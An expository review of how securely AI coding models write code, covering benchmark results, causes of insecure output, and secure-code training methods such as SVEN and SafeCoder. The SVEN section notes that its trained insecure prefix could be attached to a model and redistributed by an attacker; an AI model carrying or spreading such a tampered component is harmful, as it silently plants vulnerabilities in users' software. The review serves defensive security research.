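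Some newer models have weaknesses that their predecessors avoided. One CWEval task asks for a function that searches a text for a pattern, with the caller supplying both. Earlier flagship models used a plain text search. The newest ones from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the pattern as a regular expression, a notation for describing text that allows more powerful searches. Some regular expressions take an extremely long time to check against certain texts, so an attacker who controls both can tie up the machine (CWE-400).

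Memory and arithmetic errors also returned. GPT-4o never produced an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory, but OpenAI's newest models do. Cannavale and colleagues also found this weakness in all the relevant working code from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in none from GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attribute the change to newer models attempting more elaborate low-level code. Integer overflow (CWE-190), where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, was almost absent from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models.

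These swings are large partly because CWEval has only one or two tasks for several of the weaknesses, so a jump from 0% to 100% may mean that a model has changed its usual answer to a single task. The regular-expression result is more convincing than most because three separately trained model families changed in the same way. Even so, an upgrade that improves a model's average can make it worse at a particular weakness, so a repair may not last.

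### The same weakness in different languages

The design of a library can affect whether a model using it makes a mistake. The clearest example involves signed tokens, small pieces of data that a server issues, for instance to show that a user has logged in. The signature lets the server detect tampering. CWEval's task uses HMAC, a family of algorithms that compute a signature from a secret key, and a secure program must specify in advance which algorithm it will accept.

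Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs for this weakness (CWE-347) were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The insecure programs checked the signature with the key but accepted any HMAC algorithm. Nearly every Python program included `algorithms=["HS256"]` because the library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it decodes a token, so a model could write secure code by following that requirement, even if it couldn't identify the attack.

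Another weakness was more common in Python than in JavaScript. YAML is a format for storing settings and other data, and some YAML loaders will run code hidden in a file (CWE-502). The Python task imports an unsafe loader. Most models used it, and 80% of the working programs were insecure. The rest called `yaml.safe_load` and were secure. The JavaScript loader is safe by default, and all the working JavaScript programs were secure.

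C had the highest insecure share for 27 of the 32 models. It still ranked highest on just the 15 weaknesses that the benchmark tests in all five languages. In C, a model often has to write its own protective function where Python or Go needs a single call. Every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for the cross-site scripting task was insecure, while its insecure share in Go and Python was close to zero.

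Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path the language or prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. That fits the results for tokens and YAML loaders, but not those for unpacking archives in Go, where models mostly wrote their own check that files would stay inside the intended folder, although neither the prompt nor the library supplied one.

### Veracode's tests

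Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for weaknesses, regularly publishes tests of language models using its own static analyser. The test has 80 partly written functions, divided equally among four languages and four weaknesses, and the prompts don't mention security. *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% for the 11 models tested that summer, one point above the 55% in the first report a year earlier. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, while six models scored between 50% and 53%.

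Pass rates varied widely by weakness. Models passed 87% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83% of those on SQL injection, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection. Most of the 11 models scored about 50% overall, which is what a model would score if it passed every task of the first two kinds and failed all the others.

These breakdowns probably include older models, which makes them a poor guide to the newest ones. If they covered only the 11 models scored in the summer, the average across the four equally weighted weaknesses would match those models' 56% average, but it is 49%. Veracode's averages for general-purpose models (52%) and coding models (51%) also could not both be below 56% if they covered only those 11. The best recent models do much better on cross-site scripting than the 15% suggests. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly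 Safer Model* reports a follow-up test from August 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% overall. Its Python score rose from 70% to 85%, which is only three more tasks out of 20.

Veracode attributes the low scores to the need to follow data through a program. Parameterised queries are safe wherever the data comes from, but a model completing one function may not know whether a variable contains a user's input. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation that more training data won't solve, which seems too strong. OpenAI's flagships eliminated cross-site scripting on CWEval's short functions. One extra step in the same function would have prevented log injection there, so missing context can't be the whole reason that models leave that step out.

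In October 2026 the average rose to 62%, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The gain over that score is one percentage point, which is less than one task out of 80.

In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) points out that the October average covers 18 models instead of 11, so stronger new models may account for part of the rise. Among the individual weaknesses, only cross-site scripting changed noticeably, from 15% to 18%, while log injection stayed at about 12%. Veracode's tasks and detection method differ from CWEval's, so this is independent evidence that log injection remains a common failure.

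### Tests in real projects

A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov found a much wider gap between working and secure code. Checkmarx, another company that sells application security tools, paid for the research but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers were both working and secure.

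It is not entirely clear whether the second range is a share of all answers or only of the working code. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, the company's page about the study, presents 24% to 36% as the secure share of the working code. If that is right, the working-and-secure rate would be between about 20% and 34%. On either reading, well over half of the working code was insecure.

Kabanov also tried to improve the results without training. On the SusVibes tasks, telling a model to follow good security practice raised the working-and-secure rate by only 1 to 8 points. Asking it to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having the model first write a threat model (an account of how someone might attack the program) raised the rate to between 43% and 49%. A security review afterwards brought it to between 47% and 56%, but required four to five times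 as much computation. In several cases Kabanov checked, the model named the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks built from 100 real software projects and covering 79 kinds of weakness. In each task, the model works as an agent that adds a feature to an existing project. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, produced a working and secure solution for 11.8% of the tasks.

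Newer models have not closed the gap between functional and security performance on SusVibes, whose tasks involve work on real projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) evaluated some of the strongest models available in October 2026, and each frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. But more capable models do tend to write safer code by default. Across the paper's 13 models, those that were better at difficult programming problems had fewer security issues per thousand lines of code, with a correlation of −0.97.

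*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) found similar results when it tested six models as coding agents on 450 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 89% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only about a quarter of the 450. Across the six models, the share of working solutions that were also secure was 44% on memory safety tasks, 20% on access control tasks and under 6% on code injection tasks (CWE-94), where an attacker gets a program to run code the attacker chooses.

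The lowest score comes from RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues' set of Java tasks from real projects, where the working-and-secure rate was below 6%. Much of this reflects how hard the programming is, since most of the models' programs did not work.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Tasks | Security check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Short functions in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python | Attacks on the running program | 13% to 28% of programs from the newest flagships worked but were insecure |
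| Veracode, summer 2026 | Partly written functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python | Its own static analyser | 44% insecure on average |
| Kabanov | Short passages of code and features for real projects | The two benchmarks' own checks | 24% to 36% working and secure |
| Wang and colleagues | Functions from real Java projects | CodeQL and language-model judges | Below 6% working and secure |

Much of the difference in failure rates between benchmarks comes from their tasks. On CWEval's short functions, GPT-5.6 Sol had the narrowest gap of the newest flagships between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. Yet most of its working code was insecure when it acted as an agent on *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. The mix of weaknesses also affects the results. Cross-site scripting and log injection make up half of Veracode's test, and log injection alone makes up more than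 half of RealSec-bench, so a model that never removes line breaks from logged input will do badly on both. CWEval covers many more weaknesses, so each one has less effect on the overall result.

The tests also cover different programming languages, which affects the comparison. Java had the lowest pass rate in Veracode's test, at 30%, compared with 57% to 63% for the other three languages. RealSec-bench covers only Java, while CWEval doesn't include it. C had the worst results in CWEval but wasn't part of Veracode's test.

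The scores also measure different things, because Veracode requires code to compile but not to work. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found extremely few cases where code was secure only because it failed to do its job. But its 56% is a pass rate for security alone, so it can't be compared directly with the share of code that both works and is secure.

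## Sorting failures by cause

Researchers have grouped insecure programs by CWE number, by the mistake that several weaknesses share, by the change that would fix them, and by the reason the model wrote insecure code. A reviewer can usually identify the weakness, the mistake and the fix from the code. The reason is harder to establish, because the same insecure line can come from a model that never learned the secure version or from one that learned it and didn't use it.

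### By weakness, mistake or remedy

CWE numbers are the usual choice because benchmarks label their tasks with them, so researchers can compare results for one weakness across models. Santos de Moura and colleagues also group most of the weaknesses in their results by the underlying mistake:

- Unescaped input reaches a web page, a query or an interpreter, as in cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and eval injection (CWE-95).
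- Input selects a file or network address that the programmer didn't intend, as in path traversal (CWE-22) and server-side request forgery (CWE-918).
- The program accepts data without checking its origin or content, as with unverified signatures (CWE-347) and unsafe data loaders (CWE-502).
- The program makes a memory or arithmetic error, such as an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) or an integer overflow (CWE-190).

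These groups show what differently named weaknesses have in common, but a model can do well on one member of a group and badly on another. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2023 and 2024 on 18 weaknesses, using 18 unfinished programs for each weakness. SQL injection and command injection (CWE-78) both let unescaped input into a command, but GPT-4o avoided SQL injection in all 18 programs and command injection in only 6. Researchers also group weaknesses differently. Mou and colleagues count out-of-bounds reads as an access control problem rather than a memory error.

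*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) sorts weaknesses by the fix they need. Some require replacing an unsafe call, such as swapping Python's `pickle`, a data loader that can run hidden code, for `json`. Others require only an added check, such as a limit on the input. The researchers asked three models to repair their own programs without changing what the programs did. None of the repairs that required a replacement succeeded, because the models kept the unsafe call and added superficial checks around it. Where an added check was enough, between 0% and 3.2% of repairs succeeded. When a new prompt explicitly allowed replacements, GPT-4o-mini removed the vulnerability from 35% of the programs, but only 4.6% ended up both secure and working.

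*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) reports much better results. Its models repaired 77% of the insecure programs they received, and did best where one standard library call solves the problem, such as a parameterised query or a strong password hash. The results may differ because that study checked whether the secure pattern had replaced the insecure one, while Siddiq, Rahman and Santos ran the programs. The kind of repair may also matter, because replacing `pickle` with `json` changes the data format and can break the rest of the program, whereas a parameterised query usually fits where the old query was. In 16% of the repairs in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one, for instance by deleting a call to MD5 and storing the password as plain text.

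Other groupings serve narrower purposes. Cannavale and colleagues sort weaknesses into those that persist across releases, those that differ between model families, and those that return, which helps a developer decide what to recheck after an upgrade. Some researchers distinguish pattern-based weaknesses, which are visible in a line or two, from context-dependent ones, which a reviewer can judge only by reading more of the program.

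### Where CWE labels overlap

Xu and colleagues asked six models to predict, from the task description alone, which weakness each of CWEval's 119 tasks was likely to produce. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, named the benchmark's exact CWE within three guesses for 58% of the tasks. Parent and child CWE entries overlap, and 13 of its 50 misses included a direct parent or child of the right entry. For example, CWEval labels one task as injection into data queries (CWE-943), and in all five languages the model answered with the child entry, SQL injection (CWE-89).

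Counting parents and children as correct would raise the score to 69%. Xu and colleagues kept the strict count because related weaknesses can need different defences. In one near miss, a model confused server-side request forgery with open redirect, in which a website sends its visitor to an address the attacker chose. Both involve an address taken from user input, but following the usual guidance on open redirects isn't enough to prevent request forgery.

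### Automatic sorting with JevVibe

Sorting thousands of programs by hand is slow. In *JevVibe*, Rezvani, Behrouzi and Sadeghi (2026) tested how well models can sort them and whether the labels help with repairs. Their main classifier was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives each one a probability. They gave Jev 1,916 insecure passages from CyberSecEval and a list of the 50 CWEs that occur there. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and six older open models, which had to write out their five most likely answers.

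| Classifier | Right on first guess | Right within three | Right within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 45.8% | 76.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.5% | 75.7% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33.5% | 51.9% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 3.4% | 13.6% | 18.4% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol's first guess was wrong about half the time. Some of those errors are probably near misses of the kind Xu and colleagues describe, since only an exact match counted. The researchers also scored the guesses against CyberSecEval's own labels, which they did not verify by hand. Jev's clearest advantage was price. Labelling the whole set cost an estimated $0.28 with Jev, compared with $15.83 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

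For the repair test, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote a program for each of the 1,916 tasks, and CyberSecEval's detector passed 63.5% of the programs. A classifier, either Qwen itself or Jev, then labelled every program, and Qwen rewrote each one using the label and its definition. The pass rate rose to 66.1% with Qwen's labels and 70.7% with Jev's. With Jev's labels, the rewrites fixed 228 of the 700 insecure programs but made 89 secure programs insecure. With Qwen's labels, they fixed 129 and made 79 insecure.

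The classifiers had to choose one of the 50 weaknesses even when a program had none, which may have led to unnecessary and harmful repairs. The researchers measured success only with the detector, so they can't say whether the repaired programs still worked. JevVibe also leaves the model that writes the code unchanged. Its labels identify a program's weakness, but a developer choosing training data also needs to know why the model produced that weakness.

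### Evidence that models have knowledge they don't use

If a model uses a defence under one prompt but omits it under another, researchers infer that it knows the defence. Xu and colleagues argue that much insecure code comes from this unused, or "dormant", knowledge. To get models to use it, they built BRACE, which adds a short risk analysis to the prompt. One model reads the task and lists possible weaknesses by CWE number. The system checks the numbers against MITRE's catalogue and adds the official descriptions and remedies to the task. A second model then writes the code.

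They varied what the second model received, using four small open models and the CyberNative tasks in C++, Java and Python.

| Help given to the model | Share of safe code |
|---|---|
| A general request for secure code | 33.9% |
| Random weaknesses, with descriptions and remedies | 44.2% |
| The model's own audit of its first draft | 54.9% |
| Relevant weaknesses, by number and name only | 88.0% |
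| Relevant weaknesses, with descriptions and remedies | 91.2% |

The result for names alone is the best evidence that the model has security knowledge it doesn't use. A name such as "SQL injection" doesn't explain how to prevent the attack, so the model had to supply the defence itself. The result for random weaknesses shows that just adding security text makes much less difference. Commercial models needed even less help. Across six of them, an average of 21.8% of the code was safe when the prompt didn't mention security, 84.3% with a general request for secure code, and 95.4% with BRACE.

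The size of these gains is less certain. A small language model judged the code, and its verdicts matched human labels on 84% of a sample of generated programs. Some CyberNative prompts also specify an unsafe function by name, so a security reminder may work partly by allowing the model to depart from the instructions.

CWEval uses security tests instead of a judge. With ten attempts per task on that benchmark, BRACE narrowed the average functionality-security gap of six open models from 31 points to 9. Qwen3.6-27B's gap fell from 22 points to 3, so that model could write nearly all the defences once it had the hint. The gap for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell only from 32 points to 17. The remaining failures could reflect missing knowledge or the hint itself, which was often inexact.

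Models also fail to volunteer security advice that they can give. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained vulnerable code but asked about other problems. In one, a programmer wanted to remove stray characters from a list of web addresses, and the code also switched off the check that a website is genuine. All three models solved the stated problem, and none mentioned the disabled check. The models warned about the vulnerability in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. When they did, they often explained the cause, the possible attack and the fix more fully than the people who had answered on Stack Overflow. These models are old, but Xu and colleagues found that models from 2026 also fail to consider security unprompted.

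Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, found that the numbers a model computes while reading a program separated vulnerable code from secure code more accurately than the model's answers to direct questions. Using those numbers to adjust the model's output made its code less vulnerable. This suggests that models hold information about security that ordinary prompts don't bring out, although recognising insecure code is easier than writing a correct defence.

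### Evidence that knowledge is missing or wrong

Mou and colleagues attribute insecure code to missing knowledge and a shortage of secure training code. They tested 20 models on four tasks: completing a program, repairing a vulnerable one after being told the type of flaw, saying whether a program was vulnerable, and naming its weakness. Most models did well at saying whether a program was vulnerable, yet 21% to 44% of the programs they completed were insecure. At first sight, the models seem to have had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

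The detection scores don't support that reading, because 477 of the 531 test programs were vulnerable. A model that called every program vulnerable would score 94.64% on F1, which combines precision and recall. Two models, ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen1.5-14B, got exactly that score, the highest in the study. When models had to name the weakness, the best one, Claude 3 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 45%, and ChatGLM3-6B had less than 2%.

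Mou and colleagues report that the models rank in a consistent order for naming, repairing and avoiding weaknesses, and take this as a sign that better knowledge leads to safer code. In their published scores, however, the rank correlation between naming and avoiding weaknesses is only about 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order. ChatGLM3-6B came last at naming weaknesses but tied for fifth at avoiding them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo came fifth at naming them and eighteenth at avoiding them. The correlation between naming and repairing is stronger, at about 0.72, so a model's ability to name a weakness is a better guide to whether it can repair one than to whether it will write one.

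The repair results are stronger evidence of missing knowledge. Although the prompt named the type of flaw, the best model fixed only 66% of the programs and the worst fixed 24%. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model judged the repairs, and it agreed with human experts on 78% of a sample.

A model can also fail because it has learned something false. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five models at six levels of difficulty, from recalling facts to designing secure systems. The models answered 70% to 89% of multiple-choice questions correctly on the first attempt. Their average scores varied more when they assessed threats to 26 web applications, ranging from 47 to 93 out of 100. GPT-5 Mini scored 93 and met the researchers' strictest standard at every level, so not all models decline on harder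 tasks.

The researchers compiled 51 recurring misconceptions from the answers that scored 60% or less. For example, models treated MD5 as encryption and said that HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, prevents cross-site scripting. They accepted random numbers generated from the time of day as secure. They also assumed that using a library to build database queries completely prevents SQL injection. A model with that misconception could fail to prevent SQL injection even when the prompt names it. The researchers graded answers by hand and did not measure how often a misconception leads to insecure code. They caution that the list may not apply to later models.

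### Whether models know when their code is insecure

A model that has the knowledge but doesn't use it while writing might still notice the problem afterwards. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which wrote 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks. After each program, a separate request asked the model how likely it was that the code was secure. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and compared each band with its share of secure programs:

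calibration error = sum over the bands of (share of all programs in the band) × |share secure − average confidence|

A model that is always certain but right only 20% of the time has an error of 0.8. The average error was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen, nearly all from overconfidence. In 34% of cases, GPT-4o-mini was at least 80% confident in a program that the researchers counted as insecure. The share was 18% for Gemini and 38% for Qwen. A later comparison in the same paper, also on the Python tasks, gives lower shares of 17%, 10% and 9%.

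Part of the measured overconfidence comes from the test itself. The researchers told the models to assume that the code worked, but counted every broken program as insecure. When they left out the broken programs, the error fell by 31–39%, to between 0.15 and 0.29, though the models were still overconfident.

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos conclude that hidden conditions such as missing imports and test settings cause more of the miscalibration than weak security knowledge does. They point out that the models were even worse at predicting whether their code would work. These conditions may explain the mistaken confidence, but not why the code was insecure.

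### Where the studies agree and clash

The studies agree that models have trouble working out which weakness matters for a particular program. The models that Mou and colleagues tested rarely named the weakness correctly, and those that Sajadi and colleagues tested seldom mentioned it unprompted. Xu and colleagues' small models produced far less safe code when they audited their own drafts than when they received a list of relevant weaknesses. The list came from Gemma-4-31B, which was larger than any of the four small models, so the experiment shows that they could write the defences but not that they could identify the risks. On CWEval, Gemma-3-4B named the right weakness within three guesses for only 9% of tasks.

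The two studies got different results when models were told about the risk. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 88% of the code was safe once the weakness was named, but Mou and colleagues' models failed at least a third of their repairs after the same kind of help. Xu and colleagues used newer models and asked them to write new code rather than repair old code, and the two teams used different judges. The evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have is strongest for large recent models, which improve sharply after a one-line reminder. Small or older models more plausibly fail because they lack the knowledge. The same model can also have both problems, as GPT-4o's contrasting results for SQL injection and command injection suggest.

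### What the causes imply for training data

For failures caused by missing knowledge, Mou and colleagues recommend training on secure programs and on exercises in finding and explaining vulnerabilities. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on secure programs, the share of secure completions on their original tasks rose from 43% to 63%, but the share of vulnerable programs the model could repair fell from 43% to 25%. Adding examples of vulnerability detection brought the repair rate back up to only 33%.

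For misconceptions, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues call for datasets that target the specific errors, but they did not build one. Xu and colleagues argue that not every failure is a lack of knowledge, and they supply the missing hint in the prompt instead of training the model. ProSec, a method for generating training examples, uses the similar observation that a model can often fix its code once someone points out the flaw.

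None of these studies sorted a model's failures by cause and then trained on each group separately, so the evidence for matching training data to the cause is still indirect.

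## Training on vulnerability fixes from real projects

Researchers first looked for training examples in the vulnerability fixes recorded by open-source projects. A project stores each change to its code as a commit, which contains the code before and after the change and a short message from the programmer. A commit that fixes a vulnerability therefore provides an insecure and a secure version of the same code.

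He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, give an example from a Python website. A function took text that a visitor might have written and turned it into part of a web page, which allowed cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The programmer fixed it by changing one line:

```python
# Before
content = await self.content

# After
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The `escape` function turns characters that a browser might treat as commands into harmless text. The rest of the code stayed the same, so the pair shows exactly which change made it secure.

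### From commits to training pairs

Researchers find fixes in two main ways. Some follow links from CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, to build datasets such as Big-Vul and CVEfixes. Others search commit messages for keywords, which also finds fixes that never received a CVE number but produces many false matches. In VUDENC, a dataset built by keyword search, He and Vechev found a supposed path traversal fix that only changed a directory name but had the words "path" and "fix" in its message. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a supposed security fix that changed the rules for attacking peaceful towns in a computer game.

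Vulnerability fixes often share a commit with unrelated changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues examined 136 changes that datasets had wrongly counted as vulnerability fixes and found that 41% concerned tests and 38% were ordinary bug fixes or new features. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) reports a manual check of 70 functions labelled vulnerable in each of several datasets. The label was right for 80% of the functions checked in Devign, whose creators had reviewed the commits by hand, and for 54% in Big-Vul. It was right for 29% in D2A, whose creators relied on static analyser warnings that disappeared after a fix.

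Simple rules can remove some of these errors. *SecVulEval* (2025), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, keeps a changed function only if no other function in the file changed, or if the CVE entry or commit message names it. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model each change with its commit message, and combined the model's output with rules for discarding irrelevant code. The share of functions in their data that were actually vulnerable rose from 28.7% to 90.6%. He and Vechev's manually checked dataset scored 94.0% on the same measure.

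Each pair also needs a CWE label, which some datasets built from CVE entries already include. Otherwise, researchers can search for keywords associated with a weakness and confirm the match with an analyser's rule for that weakness.

The last step is to mark the tokens that changed. A program compares the two versions and creates a mask with a 1 for every changed token and a 0 for every other token. In the secure version of the example, only the added call to `escape` gets 1s. The fix didn't remove anything, so an equally precise mask for the insecure version would contain only 0s, and the model could learn nothing from it. He and Vechev therefore marked the whole line in insecure versions.

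### SVEN

He and Vechev used this data to train SVEN, an early and influential method for making models write more secure code. They tested it mainly on CodeGen, a family of open models that was already weak at programming by the standards of 2024. SVEN uses prefix tuning to train two prefixes, one for secure code and one for insecure code, each about 0.1% of the model's size. A developer who wants secure code attaches the secure prefix and discards the other. The insecure prefix provides a contrast during training, but He and Vechev warn that an attacker could add it to a model and redistribute the result.

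One dataset contains 803 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in Python, C and C++, selected by inspecting commits from Big-Vul, CrossVul and VUDENC. The pairs cover nine weaknesses, including SQL injection (204 pairs) and integer overflow (43 pairs). Some genuine fixes were excluded because they would work in only one project, such as those using a length check that exists only in the network tool tcpdump.

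Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. SVEN's loss has three parts:

total loss = language loss + a × contrast loss + b × preservation loss

The language loss falls as each prefix gives a higher probability to the changed tokens in its own kind of program. The contrast loss compares the two prefixes on the same changed token by computing

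P(token with the matching prefix) ÷ [P(token with the matching prefix) + P(token with the opposite prefix)]

and pushes this fraction towards 1. If the secure prefix gave the added `escape` call a probability of 0.6 and the insecure prefix gave it 0.2, the fraction would be 0.75.

The preservation loss applies only to unchanged tokens. It uses KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, to keep the model's predictions close to those it made without a prefix. The numbers a and b set the weights of the second and third parts of the loss. When He and Vechev set a too high, the generated code worked less often, and when they set b too high, the prefixes had less effect on security.

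On 18 tasks covering the nine weaknesses, a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion weights wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without a prefix, according to CodeQL. The rate was 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the insecure one. The secure prefix also lowered the share of exercises solved on the first attempt from 14.0% to 11.7% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that tests only whether code works. That is a loss of about a sixth of the exercises the model could solve, though He and Vechev consider it minor.

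To test whether manual selection helped, they also trained a model on every changed pair from the same commits. This dataset had 15,207 pairs, about 19 times as many, but the model did worse on both security and functional correctness.

### SafeCoder's data

Manual inspection had limited SVEN to nine weaknesses. For SafeCoder, a method that adds security examples to ordinary instruction tuning, He and colleagues automated the selection. They started with public GitHub commits and narrowed them down in four steps.

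| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Public commits | Over 145 million |
| Message matches a weakness, and the change affects no more than 40 lines and two files | 150,000 |
| CodeQL can analyse the project | 25,000 |
| CodeQL reports the weakness before the commit but not after | 1,211 |
| Final cleaning and rebalancing | 465 |

Five-sixths of the candidates were excluded because CodeQL could not analyse their projects, usually due to missing libraries. The final 465 pairs cover 23 CWEs in six languages.

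GPT-4 then wrote a short request for each pair, describing what both versions do without mentioning security. One request is for a Python function that generates an RSA key, which is used in encryption. The secure version creates a 2,048-bit key, while the insecure version creates a 1,024-bit key, which is too short (CWE-326). Most pairs are more complicated, but on average the changed code makes up only about 9% of a program's tokens.

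### SafeCoder's loss

SafeCoder uses one loss for the secure program and another for the insecure program:

secure loss = −Σ m(t) × log P(s(t) | i, s(1), …, s(t−1))

insecure loss = −Σ n(t) × log[1 − P(u(t) | i, u(1), …, u(t−1))]

Here i is the request, and s(t) and u(t) are the t-th tokens of the secure and insecure programs. P is the probability the model assigns to a token given the request and all earlier tokens. The masks m(t) and n(t) are 1 for changed tokens and 0 for the others, and Σ sums the terms over the whole program.

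Suppose each key length is a single token. If the model gives "2048" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the secure loss, but at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The insecure loss increases with the token's probability, so "1024" adds 0.11 at a probability of 0.1 and 2.30 at 0.9. Minimising both losses makes the model more likely to generate the longer key length and less likely to generate the shorter one.

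SVEN preserved the model's other abilities by penalising changes to its predictions. SafeCoder instead mixed the security pairs with ordinary instruction data. It combined its own 465 pairs with SVEN's 803, then added 33,000 programming examples for coding models or 18,000 chatbot conversations for general models. Training picked examples at random from this mixture and, for ordinary examples, used the secure loss with every token counted. SafeCoder repeated pairs for combinations of weakness and language that had very few, until each combination had at least 20 or 40.

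### SafeCoder's results

The researchers tested six open models on 60 tasks, generating 100 programs per task and checking them with CodeQL. The table compares ordinary instruction tuning with SafeCoder, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Secure code, ordinary tuning | Secure code, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9 | 92.1 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
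| StarCoder-3B | 68.3 | 93.0 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Code Llama-7B | 66.6 | 91.2 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Phi-2 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| Llama 2-7B | 59.2 | 89.2 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 89.6 | 35.2 | 33.7 |

Security improved by 21 to 30 percentage points. He and colleagues say the drawbacks were negligible, but every model's HumanEval score fell by 1 to 3 points. On MBPP, another set of programming exercises, only Code Llama did worse. These small models date from 2023, and the current flagships in the CWEval results are far better at programming, so the scores don't show how much the same data would help a model today.

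Each part of the method contributed to the improvement. StarCoder-1B's security rate fell from 92.1% to 87.0% without the insecure loss, and to 79.9% without the masks, which meant training on every token. The rate was 74.1% when the security training used only SVEN's pairs. Phi-2's security rate fell by more than 10 points in each of the three experiments.

SafeCoder made StarCoder-1B much less secure on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task that required a database query in Go, the model wrote secure code 81% of the time after ordinary tuning but only 5% of the time after SafeCoder. On a password-hashing task in Python, the rate fell from 97% to 3%. The newly collected pairs seem to have caused these drops, because the model did well on both tasks when SVEN's pairs were the only security data. SafeCoder also helped little with weaknesses missing from its training data.

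SafeCoder's results may also look better than they are, because He and colleagues used CodeQL both to select most of the new pairs and to judge the finished models. D2A shows how badly an analyser can mislabel fixes, although nearly all of D2A's warnings came from its analyser's least reliable category. He and colleagues found only a few wrong CodeQL verdicts in their own data. They also tested security and function on separate tasks, as He and Vechev had done, whereas later audits checked the same programs for both.

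### A larger dataset with smaller gains

In *An exploratory study on fine-tuning large language models for secure code generation* (2026, first released in 2024), Li, Rabbi and colleagues used far more data, with much less success. They merged three collections of CVE fixes into a set of 4,900 commits from 580 C and C++ projects, then fine-tuned CodeGen2-7B and Code Llama-7B on the fixed code.

The researchers compared four ways of splitting the code: whole files, functions, blocks (such as the body of a loop) and single changed lines. They had the models complete 52 unfinished programs, half in C and half in C++, 30 times each. The table shows how often the programs that compiled were secure according to CodeQL, for models trained with LoRA.

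| Training data | CodeGen2, C | CodeGen2, C++ | Code Llama, C | Code Llama, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 62.4% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| 14,622 files | 58.8% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| 32,244 functions | 60.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 65.1% |
| 79,464 blocks | 62.4% | 63.6% | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| 1,240,407 lines | 59.1% | 60.8% | 56.3% | 59.4% |

Functions and blocks worked best, probably because whole files contain too much irrelevant code and single lines too little context. An alternative method, IA3, trains even fewer numbers than LoRA and uses them to strengthen or weaken signals inside the model. Its best result was lower than LoRA's in all four columns, and it made Code Llama's C programs less secure than they were without training.

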